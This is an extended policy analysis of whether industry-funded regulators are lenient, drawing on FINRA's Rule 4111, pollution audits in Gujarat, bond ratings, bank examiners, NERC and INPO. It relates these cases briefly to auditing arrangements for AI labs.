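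In a comment letter on a proposed rule for high-risk firms, the small brokerage WestPark Capital (2019) argued that FINRA wanted to put small firms out of business because regulating them costs more than it can collect from them in fines. The point about fines is weak, because FINRA budgets on the assumption that it will collect none. But small firms take up a much larger share of FINRA's examination time than of its fees, so FINRA would save money if there were fewer of them. If WestPark is right, the funding makes FINRA too harsh on small firms rather than too lenient on large ones, although either would benefit large firms.

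To find out whether FINRA favors large firms, a researcher would have to compare cases with the same violation, similar customer losses and similar disciplinary records, and see whether larger firms pay a smaller share of their revenue in penalties. A $24 million fine is 0.08% of annual revenue for a brokerage that takes in $30 billion a year. For a firm with $2 million in annual revenue, the same percentage would be $1,600.

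### How Rule 4111 works

Rule 4111, which WestPark objected to, took effect in January 2022. It lets FINRA designate a brokerage with a serious history of misconduct as a Restricted Firm and require it to set money aside. The rule is a better test of leniency than the annual totals because it has numerical criteria, which outsiders can compare with what FINRA does.

Every year FINRA takes June 1 as its cut-off date and calculates six measures for each firm:

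1. cases against the firm's brokers that ended in the past five years with a finding, an award or a sizable settlement;
2. pending cases and investigations involving its brokers;
3. its brokers' departures from earlier employers over alleged misconduct, and those employers' internal reviews;
4. cases against the firm itself that ended in the past five years;
5. pending cases against the firm;
6. brokers who came from firms that FINRA had expelled.

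FINRA divides each number by the number of people registered with the firm at any time in the previous year. It then compares the results with thresholds for seven sizes of firm, which it set so that only outliers in each size group would reach them. To meet the criteria, a firm must reach at least two thresholds and have at least two cases or other events in items 1 to 5. At least one of the thresholds must be for item 1, 4 or 6, so pending accusations alone are not enough.

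FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* gives the threshold for item 1 as 0.5 cases per person at a firm with one to four people, so a four-person firm reaches it with two cases. At firms with 500 people or more the threshold is 0.1, so a firm of 500 needs 50 cases and a firm of 10,000 needs 1,000. The lower threshold makes the test stricter for large firms on paper, but averaging helps them, because a branch of 20 dishonest brokers would put a small firm over the threshold and hardly change the result at a firm of 10,000. Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?* predicted that the rule would affect small and mid-sized firms and not the largest.

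When a firm meets the criteria, FINRA staff check whether the cases point to a high risk, and drop the firm from that year's process if, for example, it has already fixed the problem or the cases had nothing to do with sales practices. A firm that meets the criteria for the first time can then leave the process by dismissing enough staff within 30 business days to fall below the threshold, but it cannot rehire them for a year. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a ten-person firm that has four brokers with one resolved case each. Its rate is 0.4, twice the threshold. If it dismisses three of the four, the rate drops to 0.1, because FINRA still divides by ten.

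A firm that remains in the process meets FINRA staff and can argue that they counted the wrong cases or that the maximum deposit they calculated would cause undue hardship. The burden of proof is on the firm. If it doesn't meet that burden, FINRA designates it as a Restricted Firm and normally gives it 15 days to put the money into a separate account that it cannot freely draw on. FINRA can also limit the firm's business, for instance by stopping it from opening new customer accounts. The firm can request a hearing, and in the meantime it has to deposit no more than a quarter of the amount.

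Since June 2023 the designation has also been public. It appears on the firm's page in BrokerCheck, FINRA's online database of brokers and brokerages, but only while the firm remains restricted, according to FINRA's *Rule 4111 Restricted Firm Obligations*.

The dismissal option is the most questionable part of the design. FINRA's interim calculations warn firms in advance, and a FINRA official quoted in FA Magazine (2022) stressed that these reports did not themselves make a firm restricted. According to the magazine, firms then had about 30 days to fire their riskier brokers. Firing its worst brokers makes a firm safer, which is partly the rule's purpose. But the ban on rehiring applies only to that firm. Unless FINRA has barred the brokers, they can join another firm, which then takes on the risk.

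### SLCG's search for Restricted Firms

FINRA does not publish a list of Restricted Firms, so counting them requires searching BrokerCheck. SLCG Economic Consulting did this in early 2024, nine months after the labels became public. It checked nearly 3,400 active brokerages and 12,500 inactive ones and found none with the Restricted Firm label, Rozen (2024) reported in the trade publication AdvisorHub. FINRA's spokesperson declined to say whether any Restricted Firms existed and said the latest evaluation was still under way.

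SLCG found only two firms labeled under an older rule that requires brokerages to record their calls with customers if they hire many people from expelled firms. FINRA had adopted a set of rules for high-risk firms but was visibly applying them to almost no firms.

In the later analysis that Kahn cited in Fortune, SLCG put the number of high-risk firms at 13 or more. The number was nine in a subsequent analysis. Both are much lower than the roughly 45 firms, or about 1.3% of members, that would have met the numerical criteria in 2019, before the rule existed, based on FINRA's data. Lawyers for brokerages told Rozen that their clients had dismissed brokers to stay below the thresholds, which may explain some of the difference.

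Neither of SLCG's numbers counts the firms that FINRA wrongly spared. An analyst using public records can compare a firm's disciplinary history with the thresholds but cannot see what FINRA's staff learned afterwards. The staff may have found that some cases were duplicates or that the firm had replaced its managers. Public records can also make FINRA look better than it should, because they leave out complaints that brokers have had removed.

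SLCG often provides expert testimony for investors suing brokerages, so it and its clients benefit from evidence that a firm was dangerous and that FINRA ignored it. Its finding of no labels in 2024 is still strong evidence, because anyone could check it and FINRA did not deny it. The counts of 13 and nine depend more on SLCG's judgment.

The lack of labels shows that FINRA was slow, and probably lenient, in using a power it had spent years preparing. It does not fit well with the idea that FINRA protects the firms that pay it most, because the firms that avoided labels were probably mostly small ones whose fees matter little to FINRA. Leniency toward all members, or fear of losing a hearing over a new and untested rule, would explain the lack of labels better.

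### The Reid & Rudiger decision

FINRA has since restricted at least one firm, Reid & Rudiger, a brokerage with about 300 customers. On June 29, 2026, a FINRA hearing officer upheld the firm's designation as restricted and a maximum deposit of $133,000 (*Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC*, 2026).

The firm had ten registered people in the year before the cut-off date. Its brokers had three resolved cases, two settlements with customers and one arbitration award of $98,666, so its rate was 0.3 per registered person against a threshold of 0.2. Four people had also received notices that FINRA's enforcement staff intended to bring charges related to excessive trading in customers' accounts, a rate of 0.4 against a threshold of 0.1.

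The firm could have avoided this by dismissing one broker, but it declined to. He accounted for two of the three resolved cases, and without him the rate would have dropped to 0.1, leaving the firm with only pending cases above the threshold.

Rule 4111 does not contain a formula for the deposit, so FINRA's staff had developed one.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range: 5% of average quarterly pay costs | $23,348 |
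| Top of the range: 10% of average quarterly revenue | $75,667 |
| Place in the range after scoring 8 on a scale from 3 (best) to 9 (worst) for staff, supervision and recent examinations | $66,947 |
| Doubled because customers' pending claims were large compared with the firm's capital and revenue | About $133,900 |
| Rounded down by a committee of senior staff | $133,000 |

The $133,000 deposit would have covered only about 2% of the roughly $6.1 million in claims that customers had pending against the firm. Claims usually settle for much less than customers ask for, and one of these, for $470,000, settled for $65,000, or about 14%. But even at that rate, the claims would have cost the firm more than $800,000. FINRA deliberately keeps deposits low enough for a firm to stay in business, which leaves most of the customers' risk uncovered.

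The process was also slow. FINRA's investigation of the firm's sales practices began in 2020, and the notices went out in August 2024. FINRA designated the firm in February 2026 and filed formal charges in March. The firm reported that it had ceased operations on April 29, two months before the hearing officer ruled. The hearing officer had considered the firm able to pay, and the decision gives no reason for the closure. A request for a hearing does not suspend a designation, so this one had been in force since February, but it protected customers for only about ten weeks before the firm stopped trading.

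The firm also accused FINRA of a conflict of interest, but in the opposite direction from Kahn's critics. It argued that FINRA could investigate a firm it disliked and then count that investigation toward a restricted designation. The hearing officer replied that the rule's text plainly includes pending investigations. The firm's argument has some merit, since the same organization investigates, counts and judges, but the pending cases could not have triggered the rule without the customers' resolved claims.

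This was probably the first decision after a contested Rule 4111 hearing, although FINRA has not said so. The hearing officer cited no earlier ruling on designating a firm. He also took evidence from a senior director on how the staff had devised the method for setting deposits, which would have been less necessary if an earlier hearing had approved the method. The case number, RF260001, appears to mark the first such proceeding of 2026. FINRA may have designated other firms earlier, because a firm that accepted its restrictions would not have had a hearing.

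### What academic studies found about brokers' records

The best-known study of brokers' records is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million people registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included customer disputes that ended in a payment, regulatory and criminal findings, and dismissals after allegations.

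About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, so roughly 72% of all offenders were still working in it. The firms that hired these dismissed advisers tended to have worse records. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), which presented Rule 4111 for public comment, cites the study as evidence that misconduct up to nine years old helps predict new misconduct.

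The results show that FINRA lets many people with bad records keep working, even though it knows who they are and can bar serious offenders. They don't establish that it does this to please its members, because the economists studied what brokers and their employers did, not how FINRA decided its cases. Brokerages made the hiring decisions, and any regulator would need proof of a serious violation before ending somebody's career. A settled complaint is often not proof. The high rates at some large firms look worse for FINRA because its enforcement against large firms has been falling, but the data end in 2015, before most of that decline.

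The same three economists studied FINRA's arbitration system in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, using about 9,000 disputes between customers and brokerages. FINRA gives both sides a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest. Because the lists were random, the economists could compare the arbitrators the parties chose with those they could have chosen.

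Arbitrators who consistently favored the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected than those who consistently favored customers. This is probably because brokerages take part in many disputes and learn how each arbitrator tends to rule, whereas most customers take part in only one. Arbitrators are paid only when the parties select them, so they have a reason to avoid a reputation for large awards. In the economists' model, choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 40% of that increase would come from removing the pressure on arbitrators to appeal to firms, a problem that even a well-informed customer cannot avoid.

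This is better evidence of a bias toward the industry than *Leggett v. Wells Fargo*, because it covers thousands of cases and does not depend on a secret agreement. FINRA also writes the selection rules, and its members benefit from them. Yet the same bias would appear in a court or public agency that let an experienced company and an inexperienced customer choose their judge from a list. To blame the conflict of interest, a critic would have to show that FINRA knew about the problem and kept the rules because its members wanted them.

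Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob examined 6,660 requests for expungement, the removal of a complaint from a broker's record, in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021). They found that brokers who had previously had complaints expunged were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, these brokers should have behaved much like everyone else. Part of the gap may exist because some brokers sell riskier products and attract more complaints of every kind, true and false. But the gap is large, and it means that BrokerCheck lacked information that investors could have used.

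The main weakness of the process was that often nobody argued against the broker, because a customer who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing. In 2023 FINRA began requiring three specially qualified arbitrators to agree unanimously on many requests and gave state regulators a chance to take part. A tax-funded regulator could also have allowed one-sided hearings. But the old process helped brokers and hurt investors for many years, and FINRA had less reason to fix it quickly than a regulator that answered to investors would have had.

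Expungement can also weaken Rule 4111, which relies on the same records. In October 2025 an arbitration panel agreed to expunge the $470,000 claim against the Reid & Rudiger broker, two months after the $65,000 settlement. A settlement of that size would normally count as a resolved case in the following year's calculation, so removing it from the broker's record makes the firm look safer.

### The missing comparison

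Neither the annual totals nor the three academic studies compare FINRA's members with similar firms policed by a body they do not pay for.

FINRA's average penalty is far smaller than that of government agencies, but the gap reflects which cases each regulator takes more than how strict it is. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, the average monetary sanction from federal capital markets regulators was $20.6 million in 2023. Its figures for FINRA that year, $88.4 million from 426 actions, work out at about $208,000 each, roughly a hundredth as much. Government agencies pursue major frauds and large public companies, while many of FINRA's cases concern a single broker. A few enormous cases also raise the government's average, and the median federal sanction in 2024 was only $400,000.

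Investment advisers are a closer comparison. They sell similar services to similar customers, but the SEC or a state agency supervises them without an SRO. If advisers with the same kinds of customers and the same past misconduct received harsher penalties than brokers, the critics' case would be much stronger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because advisers have different legal duties and often earn a percentage of the customer's savings instead of a commission on each trade.

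Matching individual cases would be more convincing. Researchers could take a sample of FINRA's completed investigations, remove the names and outcomes, and ask enforcement staff at the SEC or a state agency what penalty they would have sought. The sample would need to include investigations that FINRA closed without action, because the public statistics miss them. FINRA would have to open its files, and the SEC already has the authority to inspect them.

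## Experiments on whether it matters who pays the inspector

Researchers in other industries have compared inspectors under different payment arrangements, and in one case assigned them at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Under a reformed system, the figure was about 5%.

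### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them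 only a cursory review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into the reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price.
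3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. The percentages below are approximate and based on the study's estimates.

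| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

In the re-checks, 44% of readings under the old system were over the limit, so the auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations. Under the reformed system, they hid about one-seventh. Both estimates assume that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a violation.

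Auditors appear to have been inventing readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, they reported 73% of these readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who makes up a number has a reason to choose one that passes without looking too good. The practice did not disappear under the reform, where auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

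Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant in the other. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a reduction of roughly 43 milligrams per liter, where the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution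 was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

### How much of the effect came from payment

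The experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment, because every reformed plant got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but each plant could still pick its own, auditors would still have had a reason to be known as lenient. If the fund had paid more without any re-checks, auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers.

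Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before the bonuses existed, so assignment, the fund and the re-checks must have had some effect without them. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This rise is weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers introduced the bonuses for the whole reformed group at once, and something else could have changed at the same time.

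There is also tentative evidence that re-checks work even when the plant pays the auditor. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them. If so, monitoring inspectors more closely may matter as much as changing who pays them.

Unlike FINRA's budget, the central fund was raised by the researchers, and the factories neither contributed to it nor had any say in how it was spent. The experiment shows that a package including outside money can make auditors much more honest, but it does not test a fund that the inspected companies pay for and help to run.

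### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change at Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates how likely companies are to repay their bonds, comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Until July 1974, S&P charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, and after that it charged the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds help show what S&P's ratings would have been without the change.

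*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and rose to match them once it charged issuers. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues estimated that this increase lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

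S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating. This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than a uniform increase would have been.

A higher rating can also be more accurate, because an issuer that pays for a rating may give the agency private information, some of it good news. Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches at Moody's and S&P and found that more optimistic ratings from an agency paid by issuers predicted higher profits later, so the extra optimism contained some real information. Private information could also explain why S&P raised its ratings of weaker companies, since outsiders may find those hardest to judge, but it explains the link with fees less well. The agency may have both learned more from its clients and favored them.

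The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces better ratings than the alternatives, including charging investors. As evidence, it reports that even among the mortgage-related securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. If an agency raised every rating by two grades, the order would stay the same, but every rating would be too generous. Similarly, a test that correctly ranked five AI models by risk would be little help if it passed all five and two were dangerous.

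Shareholders, as well as the issuers who pay fees, can influence a rating agency. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied the period from 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. Both agencies charged issuers, so the method of payment cannot easily explain the difference. In an SRO, the closest equivalent to these shareholders is probably the industry's representatives on the board, although they do not own the organization.

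### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Many state-chartered banks in the United States are examined alternately by a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examinations are usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient examiner. State departments charge the banks fees for supervision, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge them for examinations.

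Both examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared their ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010 and found that the federal examiners were consistently tougher.

| Group of banks | Federal share of downgrades | State share of downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 27% |
| Supervised by the FDIC and a state | 60% | 40% |
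| All banks in the study | 62% | 38% |

State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. During federal turns, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

Banks failed more often in states where the gap was wider, and a bank that had received much tougher ratings from federal examiners than from state ones was more likely to get into serious trouble later. These are correlations, but they suggest that state examiners were missing or excusing real problems, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. One of the four economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in results that favor federal supervision. That matters less for the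 evidence on bank failures, which does not depend on an examiner's judgment.

The economists tested several explanations for the gap. Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider, perhaps because a harsh rating could cost local jobs and loans. State examiners were also closer to the federal standard where states spent more on training and had more experienced staff. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the gap. Nor did the prospect of jobs in finance, because examiners moved into the financial industry more often in the stricter states.

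The test of whether fees influence examiners was inconclusive. The economists did not know how much each bank paid, so they used its size instead, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. The gap was about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger. This is consistent with examiners favoring the banks that pay the most. But the gap could also be wider because large banks employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily leave state supervision by switching to a national charter.

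Agarwal and colleagues became less inclined to blame capture as their research developed. A first version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) stated that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the abstract of the published article reports no support for regulators' self-interest as the cause. Because the test of fees was ambiguous, this finding is better evidence against corruption and the hope of future jobs than against an effect of funding.

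The study also shows what happens when a strict regulator is present less often. Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both oversaw each bank in every cycle. After they began taking turns, ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks and savings institutions outside the scheme. This suggests that an agency supervising an SRO has more influence if it regularly takes part in examinations than if it only has the power to step in.

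### Officials who later work for the industry

An official may also care about who will pay them in the future. A lawyer at the SEC might go easy on companies in the hope of getting a job at a law firm that defends them. But a law firm may prefer to hire someone who has shown they can win difficult cases, which would give the lawyer a reason to be tough.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The economists judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

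Lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28% higher damages. But lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff got weaker results on some measures, possibly because the firms hiring them valued contacts inside the agency more than a record of winning.

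The economists could study only cases the SEC had brought, so their result does not cover the leniency that is hardest to see: an SEC lawyer could help a future employer by never bringing a case. POGO, a watchdog group, notes in *Revolving Regulators* that the SEC's inspector general found instances in which the revolving door seemed to help prevent enforcement. One was the Stanford fraud, which FINRA also missed.

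Later research has not settled the question. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff who leave for the private sector inconclusive. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly a third of US banks had a director who had worked for or advised a bank regulator, and that these banks faced weaker discipline and shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net. The economists attributed this to regulators' bias toward people they knew, not to an exchange of favors. Their findings and deHaan's can both be correct, because theirs concern former regulators' influence on old colleagues and deHaan's concern how officials behave before they leave. Neither effect depends on how a regulator gets its budget.

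### One client's inspector and a compulsory common fund

The evidence against industry payment is strongest when the company can choose its inspector. A factory in Gujarat could replace an auditor who reported too much pollution, so an honest auditor could lose future work, whereas a brokerage cannot replace FINRA.

| Inspector | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | How a company can get away |
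|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The factory | Hire another auditor |
| Gujarat auditor, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A fund raised for the study | It cannot |
| S&P after 1974 | The bond issuer | The bond issuer | Use another agency |
| State bank examiner | The state | Banks, through fees | Change its charter |
| FINRA examiner | FINRA | All brokerages, through compulsory fees | Leave the business |

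The results from Gujarat and S&P therefore apply much better to the voluntary AI accord of September 2026, under which each lab hires its own auditor, than to FINRA. They also partly apply to the voluntary opening phase of Hassabis's plan. The 29% rate of false reports in Gujarat is not an estimate of how often FINRA overlooks violations. The rise in S&P's ratings does not show what FINRA's fees do, because an issuer could reward a particular agency with more business.

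A regulator funded by compulsory fees doesn't need to please each company separately, but the companies can still influence it as a group. Suppose all 473 factories in Gujarat had paid a compulsory levy into the central fund. No single factory could have bought a good report, and random assignment and re-checks might have worked just as well. But if the factories had also elected much of the fund's board, the board could have cut the re-checks from 20% of readings to 2%. Every auditor would then have had less to fear from filing a false report, and every factory could have benefited. The economic model by DeMarzo and colleagues predicts this kind of leniency, but none of the studies above tests it directly.

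The bank examiners' situation is the closest to FINRA's, because state banking departments get part of their funding from fees on the banks they examine, and no bank can choose its examiner for a particular visit. These departments are public agencies, so replacing an SRO with a public agency would not necessarily end industry funding. The OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, also charges them twice a year, according to its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*.

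State bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, as critics of industry funding would expect, but the available evidence supports local unemployment and a lack of trained staff as explanations more strongly than it supports fees. Even if fees did contribute, part of their effect could come from a large bank's threat to change its charter and pay its fees to another regulator. Compulsory membership in an SRO would rule out that threat.

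## How self-regulation fared in electricity, nuclear power and auditing

Even when membership is compulsory, members may be able to block rules they dislike. The American electricity industry is the best example, because its companies vote on their own rules and publish the results. The other two cases are a regulator that the nuclear power industry runs almost alone and an auditing regulator that Congress took out of the industry's control after a scandal.

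### Electricity and the industry's ballot

Power lines connect utilities, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbors. After a large blackout in 1965, utilities set up a national council to agree on voluntary reliability rules. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), relied on peer pressure and on each company's interest in having careful neighbors. By the late 1990s, its own advisers thought this was no longer enough. NERC drew up a plan for mandatory standards, borrowing heavily from the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations (SROs), but Congress did not pass it.

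In August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards and that this contributed directly to the blackout. Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005, using NERC's proposed wording almost verbatim (First and Faugust, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, 2025). When the first standards became enforceable in June 2007, NERC's president said that voluntary guidelines had worked well up to a point but "were not enough" (ElectricNet, 2007).

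On paper, NERC has a weaker conflict of interest than FINRA. Its trustees are independent of the companies it regulates, and the law requires it to spread its costs among electricity users. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and approves its budget. NERC's penalty guidelines allow fines of up to about $1.3 million per violation per day.

FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem by a deadline, but it cannot write standards itself. The SEC has more power over FINRA, whose rules it can amend directly.

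FERC has ordered NERC to improve standards far more often than it has rejected them. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards but told NERC to improve 56 of those, so that an imperfect rule could apply while NERC worked on a better one. By March 2016 it had issued 819 such instructions. It has sent back only three standards. One of them, rejected in 2012, would have let utilities plan to cut off some customers after a single failure on the grid. FERC found the standard's wording vague and unenforceable, and noted that the standard did not address its earlier instructions.

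NERC was slow to carry out these orders. It had said in 2007 that most standards would take a year, but the average was nearly two, and after three years it had dealt with only about 15% of the first batch of instructions. One reason was that a new standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in a ballot of the industry and other interested parties. In a 2010 order, FERC found that the ballot had stopped NERC from fully complying with an instruction on how companies rate the capacity of their equipment. FERC made NERC change its procedures, and since 2011 NERC's trustees have been able to bypass a failed ballot when FERC has ordered a standard. They first used this power in 2024.

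The worst delay concerned cold weather. After a freeze in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard for protecting power plants, but it ended the project when one of its committees ranked extreme weather a "low priority", and offered guidelines and training instead. A later report found that in 2019 a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed still had no winterization provisions. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas forced grid operators to make the largest controlled power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June.

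First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, call the abandoned project perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". But FERC shares the blame, because it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011 and left the matter to NERC for a decade.

The next version let plant owners exempt themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons, gave them five years to protect existing plants, and set no deadline for some repairs. FERC approved it in 2023 because it was better than nothing, but ordered NERC to fix these points. In its June 2024 order on the following version, FERC again asked for clearer limits on exemptions and told NERC to delete all references to "reasonable cost" (FERC 2024).

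The industry then voted down the revised draft, which received 44.54% approval but needed 67% (NERC, 2025). NERC's trustees bypassed the ballot in January 2025 to meet FERC's deadline. The new standard took effect that October, more than 14 years after the 2011 freeze. FERC has asked for reports on it every two years until 2034.

This vote is more direct evidence of an industry resisting a safety rule than anything in FINRA's enforcement statistics, because the regulator had already identified the gaps and the companies were voting on whether to close them. Some plant owners may have objected to the cost of the work rather than to the protection itself, since FERC had refused to consider how they would recover that cost. Whatever their motives, the companies were able to delay the rule despite the independent trustees, because their influence came from voting on the rule rather than from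 seats on the board.

A recent standard moved much faster. FERC ordered mandatory rules for data centers in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The rules, which cover computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts, passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC may have started drafting before the order. Power companies may also have found it easier to approve rules that mainly burden others, much as the NASD was strict with the rivals of its most powerful members.

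Blackouts have rarely spread from one company's system to others since the standards became compulsory. The two major exceptions were in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011. Trees touching power lines, which caused earlier blackouts, have not set off another. First and Faugust do not rule out "sheer luck", even though they would have reason to credit FERC's supervision if they could.

### Nuclear power's private inspector

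The utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though no law required it. The plants pay for INPO and the industry oversees it, but the members have given it the authority to press any one of them to change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal licensing agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO keeps its evaluations private. If industry money and control were enough to make a regulator lenient, INPO should be among the most lenient.

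INPO sends teams with experience of running nuclear plants to inspect each plant. Between visits it collects data on equipment, power output and the number of incidents, which managers can use to compare their plant with the rest of the industry. INPO official Jeff Place said in an ANS interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), that INPO writes up an "area for improvement" if a review or the data show a large enough gap. INPO has traditionally also given each plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5.

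The scores matter because the chief executives see how their companies compare. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where executives from poorly performing plants have to answer for the results. Claims Journal (2010) credited this pressure, rather than penalties or public embarrassment, for INPO's success. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

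Operators also have financial reasons to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that this made the plants insure one another and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage. If so, membership is effectively mandatory. A second accident could also turn the public and Congress against every plant, and according to the NRC report, the industry recognizes that any one utility's actions affect all of them. An SRO that cared only about its members' interests would therefore still have a reason to be strict.

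The NRC also inspects the plants and can shut them down, so they would still be supervised if INPO were lenient. In 1990 two members of Congress asked for a review of the relationship between the two and noted that INPO's evaluations could be a useful source of information for the NRC (GAO (1991)).

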